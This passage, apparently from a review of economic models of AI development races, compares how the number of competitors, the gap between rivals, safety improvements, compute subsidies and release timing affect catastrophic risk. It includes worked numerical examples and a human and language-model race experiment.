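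They then divide the same total resources among more firms, which they call fragmentation. The industry moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and conditional risk goes up. A single firm holding all the resources would gain from speed only by getting the benefits earlier. When it has rivals, speed also helps it take the prize from them, and part of the harm from a catastrophe falls on others.

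Fragmentation adds rivals and leaves each firm with a smaller budget. As the first section mentioned, the effect of a firm's budget on conditional risk changes sign at a critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, in which case both changes raise the risk. Above the critical number, smaller budgets should by themselves make AGI safer, so the extra rivals must increase the risk by more than the smaller budgets reduce it.

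Firms above the critical number keep racing, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because losing to a rival would be worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 to a firm if there is no catastrophe, and that a catastrophe is worth −400 to every firm. At a conditional risk of 10 percent, reaching AGI first is worth 90 − 40 = 50. At 20 percent it is worth 0, and at 25 percent it is worth 75 − 100 = −25. But if a rival gets there first at the same 25 percent risk, the firm can't win the prize and still faces the catastrophe, so its expected value is −100. The firm therefore does better to race, provided that its rivals would build AGI anyway and that its own withdrawal would hardly change the risk.

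Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that this predicament could help explain why firms support industry-wide regulation, since shared constraints reduce the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. But support for regulation is weak evidence for the model, because a firm might also want rules that burden its competitors more than itself.

The type of competitor matters as well as the number. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model suggests that a government-sponsored project meant to put safety ahead of speed could improve outcomes. The project might reach AGI first by a safer route, and it could encourage private firms to be more cautious. Adding a competitor can therefore lower the risk even in a model where splitting the industry raises it, but only if the new competitor's aims differ from those of the firms already racing.

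### When the most reckless player sets the risk

A year before that paper appeared, one of its three authors reached the opposite conclusion with a different model. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), two is the worst number of competitors, and adding more makes everyone more careful.

Polborn's motivating case is the fear among physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Such a disaster would have killed everyone, whichever side set off the bomb and whoever was winning the war. In the model, each of n players therefore chooses how loosely to restrain its technology, at a level x. If the highest level chosen by anyone exceeds some unknown threshold, all players suffer a catastrophe. If not, they compete for a prize, and player i wins with probability

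xᵢ^α/(x₁^α + … + xₙ^α).

This formula is a contest success function, which turns the rivals' performance into each one's probability of winning. The exponent α measures decisiveness.

A player that is more cautious than the most reckless one gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it should loosen its restraints until it matches that player. In any equilibrium where players don't randomize, they all choose the same level of caution, even if some care much less about winning than others. Whether that level can last depends on the player that values the prize most, since it has the most to gain from being less cautious.

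Set the payoff from catastrophe at −1, from losing safely at 0, and from winning at v for that keenest player. If it loosens its restraints by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by about α(n − 1)/n² percentage points. The fraction (n − 1)/n² is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten, because a small improvement is less likely to change the winner in a crowded contest. On the other side, any added chance of catastrophe costs the player its survival, worth 1, plus its expected prize, v/n. Dividing the gain from winning by this cost gives a measure of the temptation to be reckless:

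αv(n − 1)/(n(n + v)).

In Armstrong's no-information case, a team's recklessness can hurt it only if it wins, so the expected harm to the team from its own recklessness falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of teams. In Polborn's model, a player can trigger a catastrophe and still lose the contest, so most of that expected harm remains however many rivals there are.

Polborn states without qualification in the abstract that additional players reduce recklessness, but this follows from the formula only when v is at most 1. For larger prizes, the expected prize is a substantial part of what a player stands to lose, and it shrinks as rivals join. The temptation is then greatest at about 1 + √(1 + v) players, which is three when v = 3 and four when v = 8. Since v equals e/(1 − e), where e is enmity, two players are the worst case only if enmity is at most one half. Polborn does note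 in the main text that two players are the worst case when the prize is relatively small.

As an illustration, let α = 4, and let the probability of catastrophe be (x − 1)² for levels between 1 and 2, and zero below that. The risk in the safest equilibrium is then:

| Value of winning, v | Two players | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 20% | 24% | 25% | 20% |

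These figures describe the best outcome the players can hope for. If everyone else is completely reckless, a single player gains nothing by being careful, so complete recklessness by all players is always an equilibrium too. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium, following the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that players in this kind of game will naturally coordinate on it. Coordinating seems harder for ten rivals than for two, since one careless player is enough to spoil the outcome, and the formula doesn't include this difficulty.

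### When each laboratory brings its own hazard

Gan works out the effect of extra laboratories under two different assumptions about hazard, and this helps to explain why the other models disagree.

In Gan's model, laboratories race through a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. The laboratory chooses a constant share to use for capability research, uses another 5 percent for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. If every laboratory uses 50 percent for capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan takes this duration and probability from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and presents them as an illustration, not an estimate.

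Gan measures the benefit of slowing down by the value of a month, V, which is how much one more month of delay reduces total hazard. In the baseline, V is higher when the laboratories are moving faster. The laboratories therefore speed up until V is large enough that they no longer want to go faster.

To find that point, suppose one of n laboratories considers arriving a month earlier. A catastrophe anywhere would destroy every laboratory's stake, but each laboratory produces only 1/n of the industry's hazard, so arriving earlier adds V/n to the total. One benefit is that the payoff comes sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate. The other is a better chance of the commercial prize, worth κ(n − 1)π/n. Here κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. Setting the cost equal to the benefits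 and multiplying by n gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

V = nr + κ(n − 1)π.

A laboratory will slow down only if a month of delay removes at least this much hazard. If a common rule set the same speed for every laboratory, the threshold would be only r, because the group would take all of the hazard into account and one of its members would win the prize at any speed. With Gan's numbers, r is 0.25 percent a month, and the best common rule would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent, regardless of the number of laboratories.

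When they race, the number matters a great deal. An extra laboratory raises nr because each one is responsible for a smaller fraction of the hazard. It also raises κ(n − 1)π because there is one more rival to take the prize from. The prize's share of the total, π, falls as more laboratories bring their own businesses, but not by enough to offset this. If the prize is worth three times each laboratory's other business and κ is 0.075, so that a one-year lead multiplies the odds against a rival by about 2.5, the results are:

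| Laboratories | Racing hurdle, % a month | Research share | Takeoff, months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| Four | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Gan chose κ so that three laboratories would spend 50 percent on research, so the row for three laboratories does not test the model. The other two rows are predictions. Four laboratories already use all the computing power that is not reserved for safety, so adding a fifth changes nothing. If safety knowledge did not accumulate, delay would only prolong the danger, and any number of laboratories would race at full speed.

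In the table, the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many laboratories share it. Gan also tries the alternative, in which each laboratory has the hazard it would have in a three-laboratory industry. An extra rival then no longer reduces the hazard each laboratory is responsible for, so the discounting part of the hurdle is constant. The contest part, which comes from the prize, is 6.8 percent a month for two laboratories, 7.5 for three, 7.2 for four and 6.8 for five, so the incentive to race peaks at three laboratories.

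This contest part depends on the number of rivals just as the temptation in Polborn's model does, with v as the ratio of the prize to each laboratory's other business. That ratio is 3 here, for which Polborn's formula also gives a peak at three. Total risk behaves differently because Gan's laboratories each add a separate hazard, while Polborn's players all face the same unknown threshold, so ten players at one level are no more dangerous than one. In Gan's model, four laboratories produce a third more hazard than three at the same speed, so each would have to cut its own hazard by a quarter to keep the total unchanged. The hurdle falls too little for that, from 8.3 to 8.0 percent. In Gan's calculations for one to five laboratories, total risk rises with every addition, even where each laboratory does less research. Gan calls this a numerical result and does not claim that it holds in general.

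How much risk an extra laboratory adds depends on how closely the laboratories' failures are linked. If all laboratories use similar methods and the danger comes from a flaw those methods share, the first system to reach a given level reveals most of what can be learned about that flaw, so Polborn's assumption is the better approximation. If accidents come from mistakes in particular training runs or poor security at particular companies, each laboratory is a separate source of danger, as in Gan's second version.

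### What stays the same when a competitor joins

Each of these models varies the number of competitors while holding something else constant, and what it holds constant determines which policies it can inform. Armstrong and colleagues draw every team's capability from the same range, so five teams have five chances of producing a highly capable one. In their model, merging two teams removes one of those chances. If the merged project instead kept the better of the two research groups, as it might in practice, the winner would be no less capable than before, and the private-information case would no longer give a reason to keep the teams apart.

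Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources constant in their result on fragmentation. This assumption fits a merger in which two companies combine their data centres and staff, or a break-up that divides them. It fits less well when a new company brings additional money and chips, because total resources then grow along with the number of firms.

Gan holds each laboratory's resources constant, so total computing power rises and falls with the number of laboratories. The fall from 75 to 53 percent when three laboratories become two therefore applies if one of them closes. It doesn't predict the effect of a merger, because the merged laboratory would have twice the computing power of either original laboratory and could move faster.

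## Is a close race more dangerous than a lopsided one?

Governments can affect both the number of rivals and the gap between them. Export controls on advanced chips may widen the gap, for example, while sharing research narrows it. Which policy is safer depends on whether two evenly matched rivals take more risks than a leader and a laggard.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, narrowing the gap between two teams never makes the race safer when each knows the other's capabilities. The follower can overtake only by being less careful than the leader, so the leader cuts its own safety just enough to make overtaking unattractive. It can keep all its precautions if its lead is large but must give up nearly all of them if its lead is tiny.

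### A race the laggard can still win

Stafford and colleagues find that in their model, a close race can be either more or less dangerous than a lopsided one. Two states choose each period whether to deploy a technology or wait. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see, and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. A state at level 1 can deploy only a basic version, which it barely understands. At level 2, it can deploy an equally capable but much safer version, or a more advanced one that it barely understands. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and wins without risk.

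An attempt to deploy below level 3 can win the race, cause a disaster, or fail harmlessly, which lets the race continue. If both states try to deploy at once, the more capable version goes first, or a randomly chosen one if they are equally capable. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is the enmity, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster.

A laggard at level 1 must decide whether to gamble on the basic version. Let L be its expected loss if it waits, which includes the danger of losing and the danger that the leader causes a disaster. Let p be the probability that an attempt ends the race, well or badly, and δ the probability that it ends in disaster. Ending the race spares the laggard the loss L, but a disaster costs it 1. It therefore gambles when

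pL > δ.

Greater enmity raises L, and a more capable basic version raises p.

To see the effect on total risk, suppose an attempt with the basic version ends the race 20 percent of the time. For a state at level 1, half of that is disaster (10 percent), but for a state at level 2 only 1 percent is. The advanced version ends the race 30 percent of the time, and 10 percent is disaster for a state at level 2. Each state has a 25 percent chance of moving up each period. The equilibrium with the lowest risk is then:

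| Enmity | Leader (level 2) | Laggard (level 1) | Risk of disaster with a gap | Risk once both are at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | waits | waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | waits | waits | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| 0.4 | deploys basic version | waits | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | deploys basic version | deploys basic version | 16.0% | 2.8% |

At an enmity of 0.15, the leader waits because it will probably reach level 3 first. If the laggard catches up, each state has an even chance of losing, so both start deploying the basic version and the risk more than doubles. At an enmity of 0.4, the leader deploys the basic version even while it is ahead, and the risk rises only slightly if the laggard catches up.

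At 0.8, the laggard expects to lose about 0.7 by waiting. Gambling is worthwhile when that loss exceeds 0.5 (0.10 divided by 0.20), so the laggard deploys a technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can achieve the same capability with a tenth of the danger, and the total risk falls from 16 to 2.8 percent. Neither state then switches to the advanced version, because that would raise the chance of disaster per attempt from 1 to 10 percent but the chance of winning only from 19 to 20 percent.

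A weak laggard does not gamble even when enmity is high. If the basic version ended the race only 12 percent of the time, an attempt from level 1 would have a 2 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of disaster. The laggard would then wait even at an enmity of 0.8, and catching up would again make the race slightly riskier.

Stafford and colleagues find the same reversal when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and a similar one when even the highest knowledge level remains risky. With three states and intermediate enmity, a race with two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a race with a single leader.

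In the model, outsiders therefore have two opposite ways to deal with a laggard that is about to gamble. They could help it catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating either as the default, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. Trying to widen the gap could also fall short, leaving the laggard desperate but still able to act.

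### Why the two models disagree

The two models disagree because in Armstrong's, the team with the higher score always wins. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so a beaten team is harmless. But a tie is very dangerous, because either team can turn an even chance of winning into a certain one by being slightly less careful than its rival.

Stafford's model drops this assumption. A state that is behind can still win, so it may have a reason to gamble. A state that is level may have a reason to hold back, because it gains only a little from a riskier version.

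However, the restraint between evenly matched rivals may partly depend on another simplification. States in the model choose between whole steps of capability, which in the example carry a 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of disaster. If the steps were smaller, each state might accept slightly more danger to get the first try, and the close race would be less safe than it appears.

The answer also depends on how the race can end. In Stafford's model, a laggard always has some chance of finishing first. If a race instead ended once one side was far enough ahead, Stafford and colleagues would expect the most corner-cutting when the laggard is close to giving up, so an intermediate gap would be the riskiest.

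### Pacts that need a gap of the right size

The gap can also determine whether rivals are able to stop racing. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the laggard gives up the most powerful technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

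In their model, two states can pay for research each period. Research may produce a basic AI discovery, which brings immediate benefits, and any discovery may be the breakthrough that ends the race. Research may also cause an accident that harms both states. Under the pact, only the leader does research, and each time it makes a discovery it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays constant. If either side cheats, both go back to racing permanently.

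The pact works only if each side prefers it to a race. A laggard that is close behind would rather race because it has a good chance of winning, while a leader that is far ahead has little to fear from a race and would rather keep its discoveries. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact works only when the gap is two discoveries, because the laggard refuses it when one behind and the leader refuses it when three or more ahead.

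In that example, winning is worth 1 per period and losing costs 4. If losing cost only 1, no gap would work, because the leader would have too little to fear from a race to share anything. Higher stakes can therefore make restraint possible. The result also depends on the value of basic discoveries. If they bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept a pact or stop, so a large gap prevents the race, but if they bring too much, no pact holds at any gap.

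If the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race, the gap between them will keep growing until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the money. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it leaves the laggard able to re-enter the race. Some pacts survive even when one side cannot observe whether the other is complying.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Several of those states were thought capable of building a bomb within a decade, which gave the superpowers a reason to make concessions. But historians disagree about whether the United States saw the treaty as such a bargain, and some studies find that civilian nuclear assistance makes a weapons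 programme more likely. Shared AI research could likewise help a laggard pursue the technology it had promised to give up.

### Whether people gamble when they fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race by pairing participants recruited online as rival companies. Each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, which the players split if they tied.

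A winner who had always chosen unsafe development lost all their earnings with a probability of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. The probability was proportionally lower for winners who had chosen unsafe development less often, and losers did not face this risk. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. People chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time at both the 60 and 90 percent risk levels, and their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. They chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent risk treatment, which the researchers added later.

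The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis, and the evidence for it is weak. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each additional step a player was behind was associated with about 34 percent higher odds of choosing unsafe development next (p = 0.048). When the researchers left each player's first choice out of the analysis, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen unsafe development, the estimate was reversed, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose it again. The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. Among players who had just chosen safe development, those whose rival had chosen unsafe development had about 83 percent higher odds of choosing it next.

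Part of the difficulty is that players' own choices determined their positions. A player who often chooses unsafe development will tend to be ahead as a result, which could hide a tendency to gamble when behind. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would isolate the effect of position on choices.

An experiment like this can test whether falling behind makes people take more risks when they know the rules, which is one step in Stafford's argument. It cannot show whether a close race is safer overall, because that also depends on how leaders respond. In this game, nobody could cause a disaster that harmed both players, and a player who stayed behind risked nothing by being unsafe. The prize was the same in every treatment, so the experiment did not vary enmity, and the direction of the effect depends on enmity. Even an experiment that varied enmity could not establish how hostile real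 states are or how capable a real laggard is.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the game with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. The effect of position also varied. For several models it was weak, opposite in sign to the human estimate or impossible to estimate reliably.

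In races with three to five players, the effect of position changed sign even within one model. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it did so 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal comes from the same problem as in the human data, because a model that often chooses unsafe development puts itself in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's choices depended little on position and far more on the description of the executive.

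The models may also have lost track of the race. In a separate test, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. A model that loses track of its position cannot respond to it sensibly, though the seven models in the main comparison may do better. In the multiplayer results, players tied for first also count as leaders, so these results do not separate a close race from one with a clear leader.

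## Do safer technology and more resources lower the risk?

A government can try to lower the risk from an AI race by making the technology safer or by giving developers enough resources to take precautions. In race models, either policy can raise the risk instead, because developers change their behavior in response. The direct effect of a safety improvement is how much the risk would fall if everyone behaved as before. Risk compensation is the extra risk people take because an action has become safer, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. It differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the harm.

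### A safer option that raises the risk

Suppose a state can deploy either a modest version of a technology or an advanced one, while its rival poses no danger. With the modest version, there is a 2 percent chance of disaster and a 48 percent chance that the rival wins. With the advanced version, the rival wins only 20 percent of the time, but the chance of disaster is d. If a disaster costs the state 1 and a rival's win costs it the enmity e, the expected loss is 0.02 + 0.48e with the modest version and d + 0.20e with the advanced one. The state therefore chooses the advanced version when

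d < 0.02 + 0.28e.

At an enmity of 0.5, the state switches to the advanced version once d falls below 16 percent. If safety research cuts d from 20 to 15 percent, the total risk therefore rises from 2 to 15 percent. Each further point cut from d lowers the total risk by a point, but the risk doesn't fall below its original level until d is below 2 percent. At an enmity of 0.9, the state switches at about 27 percent, so it is already using the advanced version when d is 20 percent, and the same research lowers the total risk from 20 to 15 percent.

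The state itself benefits from the research even when total risk rises. At an enmity of 0.5, its expected loss falls slightly, from 0.26 to 0.25, while its rival's rises from 0.27 to about 0.48. A single player can't lose from having a safer option, since it could keep using the old one. The harm falls on everyone else, and if both rivals switch, both can end up worse off.

Stafford and colleagues find this pattern in their race between two states, where one state's switch can also push the other into taking more risk. They vary the danger of deploying a version that a state barely understands, while a version it understands better always carries a 5 percent chance of disaster per attempt. With the other values from their illustration, a race that starts with a leader and a laggard has the following total risk in its safest equilibrium:

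| Danger per attempt of the poorly understood version | Total risk at enmity 0.3 | Total risk at enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 32% | 3.7% | 11.3% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 26.7% |
| 18% | 9.4% | 19.3% |
| 15% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

Cutting the danger from 25 to 18 percent more than doubles the total risk at the lower enmity, but reduces it by over a quarter at the higher one. At an enmity of 0.3 and a danger of 25 percent, neither state deploys unless the laggard catches up, and both then use the version they understand better. At 18 percent, tied states would use the more dangerous version. A tie is then worse for the leader, so it deploys the safer version while still ahead instead of waiting. Below about 17 percent, the laggard gambles too, and the leader also switches to the more dangerous version.

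Once every player is using the most dangerous version it can, further improvements can only reduce the risk, because no player can switch to a more dangerous one. At an enmity of 0.6, this happens when the danger falls to about 31 percent, instead of 17 percent. Greater enmity therefore lowers the level of safety beyond which improvements always help. Stafford and colleagues prove that the risk rises and falls in this way for states that are level in the race, if the better-understood version is safe enough and moderately effective. For a race with a leader and a laggard, they rely on computations over a wide range of values.

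They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until the results are good enough to cut the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states will choose it instead. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers have held back from fielding partly for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade governments that such weapons are safe enough to use. But to follow this advice, a researcher would need to know how close governments were to deploying the weapons, and one who guessed wrong could withhold a useful result.

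### When laboratories can speed up a little

In Gan's model, risk compensation cancels only part of a safety improvement. If a rule raises the share of computing power that each of three racing laboratories uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the laboratories raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. By Gan's formulas, the probability would have fallen to about 46 percent if the capability share had stayed at 50 percent, so the extra capability research cancels about a quarter of the benefit. It would probably cancel more if the laboratories could raise the capability share above 75 percent, but they must use the rest of their computing power for safety.

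More safety work leaves less hazard for a month's delay to remove, so the laboratories speed up. Gan also varies how much knowledge a given amount of safety research produces:

| Productivity of safety research, relative to baseline | Risk if research share stays at 50% | Research share chosen | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.7% | 95% | 89.1% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% |
| 1.25 | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% |
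| 1.5 | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% |

When the productivity of safety research rises above the baseline, laboratories race faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. Below the baseline, raising productivity from 0.75 to 1 makes them slow down, which adds to the direct effect. They slow down because they have more reason to wait for safety research when it achieves more.

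Safety improvements can backfire completely in Stafford's model but only partly in Gan's, mainly because the players have different choices. Stafford's states choose between separate versions of the technology, so a tiny improvement can lead them to switch to one that makes each attempt several times as dangerous. Gan's laboratories choose from a continuous range of speeds, so they can respond to a small improvement by speeding up slightly.

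A continuous choice removes the jump, but it doesn't guarantee that the direct effect is larger. Suppose a developer chooses a level of performance p to maximise 0.2p − ap², where ap² is the probability of disaster and a falls as the technology becomes safer. The best choice is p = 0.1/a. At a = 1, the probability of disaster is 1 percent. Halving a makes the developer double its performance, which raises the probability of disaster to 2 percent. The offset is smaller in Gan's baseline because, at racing speed, a 10 percent rise in the productivity of safety research lowers the value of a month's delay by only 2 percent. The laboratories therefore need to speed up only a little to restore that value.

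### The White House Accord in Gan's model

Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "police yourselves" while pressing ahead and projecting optimism. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also described it as continued self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire their external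 auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits can reduce the risk only by increasing safety work or making it more productive. If they raised every laboratory's safety share to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would be the 53.6 percent given above, and adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1 percent. Writing the accord's four steps into law would make them binding but still leave each laboratory free to choose its speed.

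This conclusion depends on how Gan represents an audit. The accord doesn't require a safety share of 25 percent, and Gan doesn't model how well auditors or board committees work. An auditor who persuaded a company to delay training or releasing an AI system until it had fixed a problem would affect speed as well as safety, which Gan's model does not allow. The accord could achieve more than Gan calculates if audits cause delays, or much less if they change nothing.

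### Why extra resources help a few firms and not many

A laboratory with more computing power could devote more to both speed and safety. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources lowers conditional risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. The expected value of reaching AGI turns negative at the same number.

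A simplified version of such a race shows why the two changes can happen at the same point. Let A be the value to a firm of reaching AGI first, and U the expected value of staying in the race. As in Lee and Wilde's patent race, a firm's incentive to hurry is A − U, what it gains by winning now instead of continuing to compete. U depends on a future outcome, so the firm discounts it. Giving every firm more resources brings AGI closer, so the firm discounts U less, and U moves further from zero.

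If U is positive, it rises, which makes staying in the race more attractive. The firm then has less reason to hurry and devotes a larger share of its resources to safety. If U is negative, it falls further. The firm now expects a bad outcome from AGI sooner, and only winning can compensate for it, so the firm shifts resources to speed.

The number of firms matters because each firm has only a 1/n chance of winning but suffers the full harm of a catastrophe whoever causes it. With a conditional risk of q, a prize of W and a catastrophe that costs each firm D, U is positive when

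(1 − q)W/n > qD.

More firms make this harder to satisfy, both by dividing the left side and by raising q.

For example, suppose W and D are both 100, q is the share of resources that the winner devotes to speed, and the discount rate is 5 percent a year. The critical number of firms is then three. If every firm's resources grow twentyfold, a firm spending everything on speed would need one year on average instead of 20. The conditional risk then falls from 23.9 to 20.8 percent with two firms, stays at 25 percent with three, and rises from 27.4 to 29.2 percent with six.

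Firms never spend so much of the extra resources on safety that AGI arrives later. With two firms, the risk of a catastrophe within ten years therefore rises from about 5 to 20 percent, even though AGI is safer when it arrives. The example also assumes that risk depends on the share of resources a firm spends on safety. If risk depended on the amount, more resources would make AGI safer even if that share stayed the same, and they would still reduce conditional risk with more than three firms.

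Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the best policy might be to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capabilities. This is reasonable if the concern is how safe AGI will be when it arrives, but less attractive if the time before AGI is itself valuable, for instance because outsiders could use it to prepare.

### Cheaper computing power

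Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a similar question by changing the price of computing power. In their model, each player buys as much as it wants and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises the chance of winning but also makes a system harder to keep safe. The odds that a player avoids disaster are proportional to

X_s^α · X_p^(−θβ),

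where X_s and X_p are the amounts of computing power it uses for safety and performance. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

If a player multiplies both amounts by c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). More computing power, split the same way, therefore makes systems safer only if α is larger than θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a player starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Quadrupling its computing power raises that chance to about 93 percent if θ is 0.5, but lowers it to 82 percent if θ is 2.

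When cheaper computing power makes systems safer, players also move some of that power from safety to performance. This reduces the safety gain but doesn't cancel it, because they shift only to the extent that systems have become safer. For two identical players, Jensen and colleagues conclude that a higher price makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. They checked this and their other claims by computer at many parameter values instead of proving them.

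A tax on computing power could therefore help or harm, depending on a technical fact about AI. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, the effect of resources depends on the number of firms. There is little evidence on the technical fact. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which training for helpfulness and for harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, but avoiding harmful answers in a chat may be a poor guide to avoiding a catastrophe.

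The effect of subsidising only one player can change sign as the subsidy grows. Unless θ is low, a small subsidy makes disaster more likely, for the same reason that a general price cut does. A very large subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the other player can hardly compete and the subsidised player can concentrate on safety. This second result assumes that the subsidised player would suffer from a disaster and values performance only as a means of winning. A company that also wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake might use the subsidy to go faster.

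When either player can cause a disaster, the best recipient of a moderate subsidy depends on θ. If θ is low, both players are willing to invest in safety, and subsidizing the less productive one prevents it from cutting corners to keep up. If θ is higher, subsidizing the more productive player improves safety more, because it relieves some of the pressure on that player. At still higher values, it is best to subsidize neither.

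In the model, whether a subsidy should go to the more safety-conscious player depends on why that player is more cautious. If it believes safety is hard to achieve while its rival thinks it is trivially easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster, the subsidy should go to the cautious player. If their beliefs are closer together, the same subsidy can do harm. If the cautious player is cautious because it expects a disaster to do more damage, it is often better to subsidise its rival. The rival then feels less pressure to cut corners, and the cautious player gives up less safety to compete, even when it falls behind.

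## Does competition make firms deploy too early or too late?

Most of the models discussed so far concern how fast rivals develop a technology and how much care they take. A firm with a working system must also decide when to release it. Competition can make it release too early or too late, depending largely on whether releasing first benefits a firm more than releasing second.

### Preemption games and waiting games

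In a preemption game, the firm that releases first gains more than the one that releases second. If one firm plans to release in June, its rival gains by releasing in May, so the first firm moves its release to April. The date keeps getting earlier until going first is no better than going second. Both firms hurry because the other might release first, whereas in the patent races described earlier, a head start could make a rival give up.

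In a waiting game, a player gains more by moving second than by moving first. Two oil companies with neighbouring plots may each want the other to drill first, because both will learn from the result whether there is oil. If the players lose something by waiting, economists call the game a war of attrition.

Whether waiting is safer depends on what firms are waiting to do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology. If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, each wants to stop second, so waiting prolongs the danger. If firms are instead deciding whether to release a product, waiting postpones the danger.

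### One model with both outcomes

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) combines the two games. Two firms each have a system that is unsafe with probability λ. In each of two periods, a firm with the whole market earns 1 if its system is safe and pays a liability of L if it is unsafe. If the firms share the market, each firm's earnings or liability is proportional to its share.

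A firm that deploys in the first period finds out whether its system is safe, and withdraws it if not. A firm that waits can run a beta test, which detects an unsafe system with probability β and never raises a false alarm. It also sees how its rival's system performed, which is informative if the safety of the two systems is correlated. The parameter ρ measures this correlation. At ρ = 0 the systems are independent, and at ρ = 1 they are either both safe or both unsafe. If a firm deploys a safe system first and its rival joins later, the first firm keeps a share k of the market, where k is more than half.

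Choi and colleagues compare the firms' choices with those that would maximise their combined profit. In a race to the bottom, both firms deploy early, although they would earn more if neither did. With insufficient entry, fewer firms deploy early than would maximise combined profit.

When ρ = 1 and both periods count equally, a firm's expected profit is

- (1 − λ) − λL/2 if both deploy early,
- [(1 − λ) − λL(1 − β²)]/2 if neither does,
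- (1 − λ)(1 + k) − λL if only this firm does, and
- (1 − λ)(1 − k) if only its rival does.

With L = 1 and k = 0.75, these formulas give one example of each distortion:

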